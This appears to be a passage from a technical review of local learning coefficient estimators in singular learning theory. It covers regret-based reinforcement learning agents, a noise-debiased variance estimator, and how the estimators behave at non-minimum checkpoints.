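A more cautious approach is to use only losses for which w* is close to a minimum. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studies agents trained to reduce regret, the gap between the reward they obtain and the best possible reward. The regret depends on two adjustable constants. The paper states that the estimator can be read as an approximation to the true coefficient near any local minimum of the chosen loss, and that changing the constants does not move the set of global minima or the sets belonging to intermediate phases. One can therefore train agents with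 different constants and compare them all under one fixed loss. The same reasoning does not apply to the ResNet18 experiments with a weight penalty, because removing the penalty moves the minimum. The comparison still requires a fixed loss, since two losses can share a minimum and have different coefficients there, as w² and w⁴ do.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses the variance of the sampled losses, the counterpart of the heat capacity, so it does not need to subtract the loss at w*. The paper first tests K = u² and K = u²v² with nβ = 10⁴, adding an unknown constant and random evaluation noise to each loss. The noise needs correction because the variance is multiplied by (nβ)², so noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would add 100 to a coefficient of ½. The paper then turns to deep networks during training, which it describes as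 off-equilibrium.

In a quadratic bowl with a weak pull, the variance-based estimate is d/2 even if the chain starts high above the bottom, as long as samples from the descent are discarded. With a strong pull, a slope adds (nβ)²|∇L|²/γ to this estimate and subtracts the same amount from the usual one. At the bottom of a quadratic bowl, the variance-based estimate is never larger than the usual one, at any γ. If it is larger at a checkpoint by more than sampling error can explain, that would indicate a slope or some other departure from a simple minimum, even if the usual estimate is positive and stable.
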